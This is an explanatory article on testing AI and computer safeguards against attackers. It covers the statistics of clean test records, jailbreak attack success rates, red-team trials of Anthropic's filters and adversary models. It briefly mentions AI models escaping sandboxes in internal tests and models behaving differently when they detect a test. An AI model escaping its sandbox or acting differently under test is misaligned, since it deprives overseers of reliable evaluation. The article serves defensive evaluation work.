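# Testing safeguards that fail only under attack

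## Failures that only an attacker can cause

In computer security and AI safety, a safeguard is a control meant to prevent or detect a harmful act. Companies put safeguards on email accounts, bank cards, web browsers and, more recently, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these safeguards work in all ordinary use and fail only when someone tries to break them. Benign testing, which uses ordinary inputs not chosen to defeat a safeguard, therefore reveals little about how well they withstand attack. Security engineers, auditors and AI developers have responded with tests that include an attacker or a stand-in for one.

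Most of the safeguards around AI systems are filters, monitors or sandboxes. A filter blocks inputs or outputs that it classifies as harmful, as a spam filter does with email. It fails when something harmful gets through, which is a missed attack. A monitor watches activity and raises an alarm for a person or system to act on. For example, a bank's monitor flags an odd card purchase abroad, and a clerk calls the customer. If it fails to flag a thief's payment, that is a missed alarm. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. A browser runs a website's code in a sandbox so that the page cannot read the files on the visitor's disk. A sandbox fails when the program affects something outside it, which is an escape. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes incidents in which AI models under internal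 test at the two companies did this.

### Who chooses the inputs

Any of these safeguards can fail by accident. A spam filter, for example, occasionally passes a junk message that the sender made no effort to disguise. The number of accidental failures in one month of ordinary traffic will probably be similar the next month, because the traffic will be similar. An adversarial failure happens because someone searched for an input that breaks the safeguard. Last month's traffic is no guide to how often that will happen, because it depends on whether anyone is searching, how skilfully, and for how long.

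Suppose a filter can receive 100 million different inputs and lets something harmful through on 100 of them. If ordinary users send inputs at random, each input has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a fault. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

An attacker needs only one of the 100. Blind guessing without repeats takes about 990,000 tries on average, which a script sending ten a second can make in a little over a day. Few attackers guess blindly, though. If the filter's responses let an attacker narrow the search to 10,000 inputs, 50 of which get through, the chance per try rises to 1 in 200. Once the attacker finds an input that works, they can send it again and the filter will fail every time.

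So the same filter, with the same faults, has a failure rate of one in a million, one in 200 or 100%, depending on who is using it. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the filter fails and $P(x)$ the probability that the user sends input $x$. The failure rate is $\sum_{x \in F} P(x)$. The filter's designers have some control over $F$ but none over $P$, and an attacker chooses a $P$ concentrated on $F$. If the developers find and fix 50 of the 100 faults, the accidental failure rate halves, but the rate for an attacker who already knows one of the other 50 stays the same.

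Benign testing can be even less informative because real traffic is not a uniform sample of all possible inputs. People phrase ordinary requests in ordinary ways, and the faults may appear only on inputs that no ordinary user would write. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on inputs built to fool AI classifiers, raises a similar possibility, that such inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though they lie close to virtually every test case. The paper leaves open how common they are.

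In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by exploiting a weakness in its play rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the same attack and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. KataGo is not a safeguard, but its record against ordinary strong players was a very poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker.

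Software that billions of people use can also work well in ordinary use and fail under attack. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) cites the hacking contest Pwn2Own, where one entrant, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge in a single year. Nearly all of those browsers' users had noticed nothing wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, and adds that AI systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack.

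### Misses, false alarms and the attack success rate

A safeguard can miss an attack or raise a false alarm by blocking or flagging something harmless. The attack success rate, the usual summary of misses, is the share of attempts that get past the safeguard. It means very little without a stated attacker, attempt budget and scoring rule.

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of tries. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, since $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier study in which a new attack method scored 89% against a language model and an established one scored 31%. The study used the best of 392 responses to each harmful request for the new method, but only a single response for the established one. Its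 conclusion that the new method was more effective does not follow, because the two scores measure different things.

In a further experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model undisguised harmful requests and counted a request as successful if any of 50 responses complied. By this measure, 83% of the requests succeeded. In an earlier evaluation of the same model, which used a different judge, the best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88%. Much of the success attributed to clever attack methods seems to be achievable just by repeating the request.

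The measured success rate also depends on the judge, a person or more often a program, that decides whether each response counts as harmful. Judges make mistakes. If a judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes, then a true success rate $a$ produces, on average, a measured rate of $ta + f(1-a)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 60% for the first system, where $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, and 46% for the second, where $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

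Even an accurately measured attack success rate can mislead on its own, because a safeguard that blocks or flags everything brings it to zero. A filter that blocks every message stops every attack, and a sandbox that refuses to run any program has no escapes. A monitor that raises an alarm at every event never misses an attack, but the people checking the alarms will soon stop. These safeguards pass every attack test but are useless, so testers have to report false alarms as well as misses.

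Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a trial of a prototype filter for one of the company's Claude models. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a subject area. The organisers set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten with a single method. The accompanying research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A filter that refuses so much traffic will stop many attacks without recognising them as attacks, so it is hard to know how much of the trial's result came from detecting attacks.

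Later versions look better because results for both attacks and harmless queries are available. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, Anthropic found that an updated filter cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals rose by only 0.38% on a sample of ordinary conversations. For the next generation, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, with no universal jailbreak after 1,700 hours of attack. Per million harmless queries, 0.38% is 3,800 refusals and 0.05% is 500. NIST recommends that developers always measure such qualities together and plot them against each other. It also notes that if one safeguard stops more attacks and another raises fewer false alarms, neither is simply better.

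### Herley's argument

Good scores on both counts still do not entitle anyone to call a safeguard secure. The clearest statement of why comes from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, a paper in the journal PNAS, argues roughly as follows:

Calling a system secure means saying that bad outcomes will never happen to it.

Premise 2: People can recognise a bad outcome once it has happened.

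Premise 3: No period of uneventful use, however long, rules out a bad outcome later.

Preliminary conclusion: Observation can show that a system is insecure, but can never show that it is secure.

To refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, someone would have to produce a system that is secure without it.

Main conclusion: No observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security.

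Herley reports using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that the password is safe, and it does not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it. Böhme recounts a case in which a long record without incident was misleading, because ordinary use gave people no reason to suspect a flaw. Google released an image-cropping tool with a version of Android in 2018, and in 2023 researchers discovered that the cropped files still contained the parts of the pictures that users had cut away.

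The main conclusion is that precautions pile up, because if nobody can ever point to a secure system, nobody can show that a given precaution was unnecessary. A newly discovered attack can add a measure to the list, but no observation can remove one. In Herley's words, "once we go wrong we stay wrong". A user who follows the standard advice and keeps a separate strong password for each of 100 accounts has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which no one can do. Claiming only that a measure *improves* security does not solve the problem. If users with and without the measure fare equally well, its defenders can reply that the attack was rare, that attackers chose an easier route, or that the measure was a sensible precaution that happened not to be needed.

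Mathematical proof solves only part of the problem, because every security proof relies on assumptions about the attacker and the machine. The designers of seL4, a small operating-system core, wrote 200,000 lines of proof that its 8,700 lines of code kept data confidential. Böhme reports that four years later, researchers found that a processor flaw that the proof had not modelled broke this guarantee.

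### Claims that a test can refute

The claims that Herley finds unfalsifiable are mainly of the form "you need this filter". A tester can still disprove the claim that the filter is *enough* with one successful attack. But no test can confirm that claim if it covers every possible attacker for all time.

The remedy is to make a narrower claim. Herley also suggests this, as a "partial answer", by stating the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. The owner of a filter might say that a skilled outsider with an ordinary user account and 100 hours to spend has less than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A tester can recruit twenty such people, give each 100 hours, and count how many succeed. If eight succeed, the claim is false. If none does, the claim has passed a test it could have failed, though twenty people are too few to establish a figure as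 low as 5%.

Claims about what an attacker can do must be worded precisely. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition that spoils a claim, because after any failed attack one can say that the attacker lacked motivation. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot give the general rule that the vaguer a claim is, the easier it is to support and the harder it is to refute. The usual protection against vagueness is an adversary model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, skill and budget. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly has developers state what the safeguards must achieve and, ideally, which threat actors and assumptions they have in mind, before anyone gathers evidence.

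A claim that a safeguard will withstand attack for a limited time can be refuted. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered version of Claude to public attack for a week, and one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. This refuted the prediction that nobody would find one in a week of public testing.

A result about the stated attacker applies in practice only if real attackers resemble that one. It does not cover an attacker with ten times the budget, or with a kind of access that the adversary model left out. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find, and cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, then some prompt exists that will trigger it. NIST still defends testing by attack because it can close off enough routes to push the difficulty of an attack beyond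 the effort or ability of would-be attackers. That seems right as a goal, but testing the filter cannot show how much effort would be too much for them, because that depends on the attackers.

Böhme responds to the same predicament by treating each security claim as provisional. Someone looks for a counterexample, engineers repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and the search begins again. Several established methods can supply counterexamples, or evidence that a search found none. In red-team testing, people or programs act as attackers and try to defeat the safeguard. Fault injection means deliberately putting a known error, flaw or attack into a system to see whether the safeguard copes with it or catches it. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a working system with its owner's permission and within agreed limits. Audit sampling means checking a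 selection of records or items to judge how much wrongdoing the rest could contain.

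## What a test record without failures proves

A null result, meaning a test that found no failure, puts an upper limit on how often a safeguard fails. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials, each with the same unknown chance $p$ of a failure. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck, so the tester can rule out every $p$ for which the chance of a clean run is below some small figure, usually 5%. The cut-off comes from

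$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

The same formula gives the number of trials, all of them clean, that a tester needs in order to exclude a given rate:

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence |
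|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

A team that runs 1,000 trials a day without seeing a failure can exclude a failure rate of 0.1% in three days, but excluding a rate of one in a million would take more than eight years.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1%, a tester would still see 299 clean trials in a row just under 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a low rate seemed before the test.

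Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 60 uneventful operations can exclude only a complication rate above about 5%. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that an unseen side effect can end up with a higher official frequency than it really has. The figure $3/n$ is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it.

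If all twenty outsiders spent 100 hours each on the filter and failed to find a universal jailbreak, the test would give an upper limit of 14% on an outsider's chance of finding one. To support the claimed 5%, the tester would need 59 people to spend 5,900 hours in total and all fail.

Most public tests of AI models are too small to rule out low failure rates. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, so a perfect score gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3% for the smallest sets and 0.6% for the largest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts would pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time. It would pass a test of 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight that Kaur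 reviewed, 12% of the time.

### From a clean record to safety

The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the trials. To conclude that a safeguard will work in use, a tester has to argue something like this:

1. The trials resemble real use.
2. The trials are independent of one another.
3. Whoever scores the trials recognises a failure when it occurs.
4. Nobody changes the inputs in response to the safeguard.

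Therefore, with 95% confidence, the safeguard fails in real use at a rate below about $3/n$.

All four premises can be false, and a clean record gives no warning when they are.

### Do the trials resemble real use?

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on the mix of inputs the tester drew from. Kaur gives a short proof that nothing follows about any other mix. Suppose all the failures lie in one region of the possible inputs, and the test almost never draws from that region while real users almost always do. The tester will see no failures, and the safeguard will fail nearly every time somebody uses it. Real cases are seldom so extreme, but the tester still has to give some reason to think the test inputs are distributed like those in real use.

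Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

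Kaur also measured the gap for two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing their wording with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. They were never meant to represent ordinary traffic, and this result shows that they don't. They could still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with. Beyer and colleagues give some reason to doubt the resemblance, since the prompts in common test sets are mostly short, repetitive, single messages in English.

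A tester can at least state the mix of conversations tested. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define random processes that generate whole conversations, draw conversations independently from them, and calculate 95% confidence limits on the chance of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, the lower limit reached 70%. Such a result covers far more conversations than a fixed list could, but only in the proportions in which the chosen process generates them. The limits don't apply to an attacker who composes conversations in some other way.

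### Are the trials independent?

Testers who need 10,000 prompts usually write a smaller number of templates and have a program vary the wording. If a filter blocks one prompt, it will probably block others from the same template, so each extra one adds little information.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let $m$ be the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ the correlation within families, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between families. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information, is

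$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts in 100 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. Dividing 10,000 by $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$ gives an effective sample of about 200 independent prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.03% to 1.5%.

Making the families larger would not help. With 100 families and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, even with a million variants of each template. Using 1,000 families of ten instead, for the same total of 10,000 prompts, would raise it to about 1,800. The effect can be severe when the repeats are nearly identical. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same language model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent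 ratings.

The correction is approximate because it is really a formula for variances. When the families matter, Kaur recommends a model that gives each family its own failure rate (a beta-binomial model). In the example, that model puts the upper limit at about 0.6%, as if the test had roughly 520 independent prompts. If all the prompts in a family passed or failed together, the test would amount to 100 observations and the limit would be 3%. The 0.03% figure is far too low whichever of these is closest to the truth. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for clusters of related prompts in real AI benchmarks can triple the margin of error.

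Published results often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the rate of harm per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive.

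Testers can also mislead themselves by restarting the count after a failure. Stopping a clean run early leaves the bound valid, though looser because $n$ is smaller. But suppose a tester patches the filter after each failure and starts again from zero, aiming for 299 clean trials. If the patches do nothing and the true rate stays at 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, and the chance of at least one clean run in fourteen attempts is about even. A patch can also introduce a new fault. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which testing does find failures and developers want to know how likely the next output is to show a new kind. It gives an upper limit on that probability that stays valid however often they check it while deciding whether to continue.

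### Does anyone notice the failures?

A count of zero failures may mean only that the scorer missed them. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

The effect on the bound is simple to work out. If a scorer recognises a share $t$ of the real failures, then a trial has a chance $tp$ of producing a failure that the scorer reports. A run of $n$ trials with nothing reported therefore shows only that $tp$ is below about $3/n$, which means

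$$p < \frac{3}{tn}.$$

After 3,000 trials with no recorded failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% if the scorer catches every failure, 0.2% if it catches half and 0.5% if it catches a fifth. If it catches none, the trials set no limit.

The tester has to know $t$ to use this formula. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates $t$ and the scorer's false alarm rate from a small set of answers labelled by people, then adjusts the pass mark with the formula for a judge's errors that Chouldechova and colleagues use. With no false alarms and $t = 0.8$, a tolerance of 1% becomes 0.8%, and the number of clean trials needed rises from 299 to 373. The estimate of $t$ is also uncertain. At 95% confidence, a scorer that catches 20 out of 20 known failures may still miss as many as 14% of failures in general. The labelled failures may also be easier to spot than the ones an attacker would cause.

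A test record without failures can be badly misleading even when there is no attacker. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which, read naively, would put the failure rate below 3%. People who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model also judged the quality of each conversation, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model flagged a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 220. Zhang and colleagues note that no statistical correction can recover the true failure rate from a gate that reports zero failures whatever that rate is.

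### What if the inputs respond to the safeguard?

Tests of drugs and bridges can also have unrepresentative, correlated or badly scored trials. A safeguard has the added problem that people watch how it responds and change what they send.

The filter described earlier fails on 100 of 100 million possible inputs. A tester who sends it 10,000 random inputs will almost certainly see no failures and can put the failure rate below 0.03%. That is correct for random inputs, where the real rate is one in a million, but the rate is 100% for an attacker who has found one of the 100. Running three million or thirty million random trials would give a more precise estimate for random inputs without changing the attacker's rate.

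One solution is to count a whole campaign as one trial, in which an attacker studies the safeguard and adapts to it for a fixed time. The attacker can then adapt freely within a trial, but the tester must recruit, equip and pay attackers in the same way for every trial. Kaur insists on this way of counting. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start with a different person or random seed and no shared information. After a single failed campaign, the 95% upper limit on a campaign's chance of success is 95%.

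In Anthropic's first trial of its filter, 183 people spent about 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The hours were not independent trials, so dividing three by 3,000 to get an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of finding one would be wrong. If the participants worked separately, there were at most 183 trials, and the upper limit is about 1.6% for someone recruited in the same way and putting in similar effort. An attacker who makes many more attempts has a higher chance, which the trial did not measure.

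Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that if testing ends once a system passes, a clean record cannot rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until then and keeps access afterwards.

### How far a null result should move belief

An upper limit does not tell a decision-maker how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur's answer is to compare two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has an elevated failure rate $p$. Under the second, the rate is acceptable, and Kaur usually sets it at half of $p$. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the chance of a clean run under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

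$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of an elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

For a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of the elevated rate at 44%. Kaur also expresses the result in bits, where one bit of evidence halves or doubles the odds, and this clean run provides 0.375 bits. If the elevated rate is 1%, the same run provides 3.78 bits and lowers the chance from 50% to 7%. A clean run of 520 prompts can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how rare the harm is.

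| Elevated rate | No failure in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the elevated rate |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the elevated rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the elevated rate |

In the entry for one failure at 1%, the single failure counts in the system's favour because an elevated rate of 1% would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. For rare harms, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run. These figures apply only to claims about rates, and one reproducible success refutes a claim that nobody can get a certain output from the system.

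Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, a benchmark reaches its ceiling when it finds no failures, and rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise that ceiling. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a result with no failures can halve the odds of an elevated rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, the same result lowers the odds by less than half. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because nobody has good figures, but argues that testers who suspect one is should look for other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks.

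These results depend partly on the choice of hypotheses, because an acceptable rate set at half the elevated one is hard to tell apart from it. If the alternative were a system that never fails, the 520 clean prompts would carry 0.75 bits instead of 0.375, and the limit for 100,000 prompts would fall to about 0.7 in 100,000. This factor of two is small compared with the factors of ten or a hundred by which the public tests are too short.

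The amount of evidence a decision requires depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should want those odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

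### Testers who succeed against everything

Kaur's framework extends to any testing procedure, including a team of human attackers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the procedure succeeds against a weak safeguard and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. If the procedure fails, the evidence in favour of a strong safeguard is

$$\log_2 \frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1} \text{ bits per independent trial.}$$

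Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break a safeguard, the odds that the safeguard is weak drop by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits, so a 50% chance becomes 10%. With a fixed set of prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as that one failed campaign. Suppose another team also breaks 90% of weak safeguards, but 85% of strong ones. Its failure provides only about 0.6 bits, and the 50% becomes 40%. Five failed campaigns by this team, at 2.92 bits in total, provide less evidence than one by the first. If a team broke both kinds of safeguard equally often, its failure would provide no evidence about which kind it had faced. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration.

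A null result is informative only if the team's attacks succeed more often against weak safeguards than against strong ones, so the team needs to know both rates. A high success rate against weak safeguards is not enough, because the rate could be just as high against strong ones. The team can estimate $q_1$, the rate against weak safeguards, by attacking a system known to be weak. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The estimate would be too high if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

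The other rate, $q_0$, is harder to get because it requires a safeguard known to be strong. If Herley is right that no observation can show a system to be secure, nobody can identify one with certainty. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper bound for $q_0$, which gives a lower bound on the evidence. That is reasonable, but a sceptic can always choose a bound high enough to make the evidence negligible, so much of the disagreement over a clean red-team result will be about $q_0$.

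Outsiders can currently rarely do even the simpler calculations. In nine public reports on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials. None of the reports described how the trials depended on each other.

### Lessons from life-critical software

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear control systems ran into the same limit much earlier. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure, and running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

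Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem through belief, and get a similar answer. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it will survive for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. After such a test, an observer can be confident of a million failure-free hours only if they were nearly that confident before it.

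Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. Testing reveals the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly matter when failures are accidental, but an attacker who discovers one may be able to trigger it at will.

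Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program. Similarly, a filter and the monitor behind it may miss the same attacks, so simply multiplying their miss rates is not justified.

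Butler and Finelli call the result "a terrible bind". Engineers can lower the requirement to something testable or give up on measuring whether they have met it, and Butler and Finelli find neither appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini consider other evidence that might fill the gap. A developer's record with similar products helps a little. If all ten earlier products met the standard, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting it, and that is generous, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Building each version as a small change to a trusted one is good practice, but even a small change to software can make it worse. Combining a good development record with a long test without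 failures gives more confidence than either alone, though in their judgement not dramatically more.

They prefer to design the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection has to come from separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a test team can run.

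## Specifying the attacker

Thirty thousand trials without a failure can support an estimate of the failure rate of a nuclear protection system because accidents do not adapt to the system's design. Attackers adapt to the design of a filter, monitor or sandbox, so its failure rate holds only for a particular attacker. The tester specifies that attacker in the adversary model.

### The parts of an adversary model

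Several parts of the attacker model are unspecified in the earlier claim that a skilled outsider with an ordinary account and 100 hours has less than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

| Part of the model | What the claim specifies |
|---|---|
| Goal | A universal jailbreak |
| Knowledge of the design | Whatever an outsider can find out |
| Access | An ordinary user account |
| Skill | "Skilled" |
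| Time | 100 hours |
| Money | Nothing |
| Number of attempts | Nothing |
| Cost of being caught | Nothing |

Two competent testers could fill in the gaps differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same filter.

The cost of being caught is easy to overlook. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, and each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of getting the attacker's account closed. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

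$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

If each attempt has a chance $p$ = 1% of succeeding and the attacker's account is never closed, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If 5% of failed attempts lead to closure, the chance of success drops to 17%, and if 20% do, it drops to 5%. But in the 5% case, an attacker who can open ten accounts in turn has an 84% chance. Closing accounts therefore protects the filter only if new accounts are hard for the attacker to get. A test that lets participants continue after a closure measures the filter against an attacker with unlimited accounts.

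Time and the number of attackers also matter. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success in 100 hours and the hourly chance stays constant, the chance is 40% in 1,000 hours. If twenty people work separately for 100 hours each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, even though the filter meets its 5% target for each of them. One success may be enough for everyone if it is a universal jailbreak, since the finder can share it.

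An attacker with money can buy more of the other resources, such as accounts, computing power or an expert's help. A limit of 100 hours means little if the attacker can pay ten people to work 100 hours each. Skill is harder to define, because "skilled" could describe a chemist who has never attacked a language model or a professional tester who knows no chemistry. Expertise can make a large difference, as the AI safety organisation FAR.AI found when it compared random attacks with expert-guided ones.

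A test also needs to define the attacker's goal carefully. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaks as a triple $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$, where $s$ is the rule for what counts as a success, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests the attacker wants answered, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of conditions, including resources and information. A measured success rate estimates the probability that these three define, so changing any of them changes what the test estimates.

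They also checked ten requests about political activities from a published test set against OpenAI's usage policy. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, reports in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that one request clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% on leading models for this category. Nine of the ten requests are therefore poor evidence about an attacker who wants something the policy clearly forbids.

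### Attack potential under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international scheme under which laboratories test the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Its testing manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), reduces most of an adversary model to a single number, the attack potential. The laboratory looks for ways to defeat the product, tries them when analysis alone cannot show whether they work, and adds up points for what each successful attack requires.

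| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

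The lowest total for any successful attack determines which of five levels of vulnerability testing the product can pass. That total must be at least 10 points for levels 1 and 2, 14 for level 3, 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. A product evaluated at level 5 fails if its lowest total is 21, although it would have passed at level 4.

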